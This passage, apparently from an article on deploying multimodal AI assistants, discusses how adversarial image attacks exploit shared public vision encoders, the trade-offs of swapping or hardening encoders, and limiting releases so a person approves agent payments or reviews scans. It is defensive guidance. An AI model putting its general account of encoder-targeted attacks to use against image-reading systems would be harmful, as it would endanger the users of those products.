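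Changing the encoder makes sense when the team's tests show that most of the damage depends on sharing the public encoder. The swap is practical for many assistants. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 210 assistants from 70 encoders and three language models. They also developed a score that predicts, without training an assistant, how well an encoder will work, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.90.

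Both the score and the benchmarks measure performance on ordinary pictures, so a team still has to test the candidates against attacks itself. Versions of SigLIP 2 filled the top ranks, and if every team picks the top-ranked model, their products will again share an encoder. Replacing one ordinary encoder with another mainly protects against attacks fitted to the old encoder's weights. A hardened encoder reduces the underlying vulnerability, but it is less accurate on clean images, so the product must be able to tolerate that loss.

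The team should not deploy the product if strangers control the input, one failure does serious and lasting harm, and nothing can catch the mistake in time. A narrower release may still be possible. For example, an agent that can't safely make payments can prepare them for a person to approve. Software that can't safely clear scans can suggest which ones to read first, as long as a doctor reads them all soon enough.

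In CLIP's 2021 model card, OpenAI states that any deployed use of the model is "currently out of scope" and that even image search in a restricted setting needs thorough testing with a fixed list of classes. A company that puts CLIP into a product can't substitute OpenAI's tests for its own.
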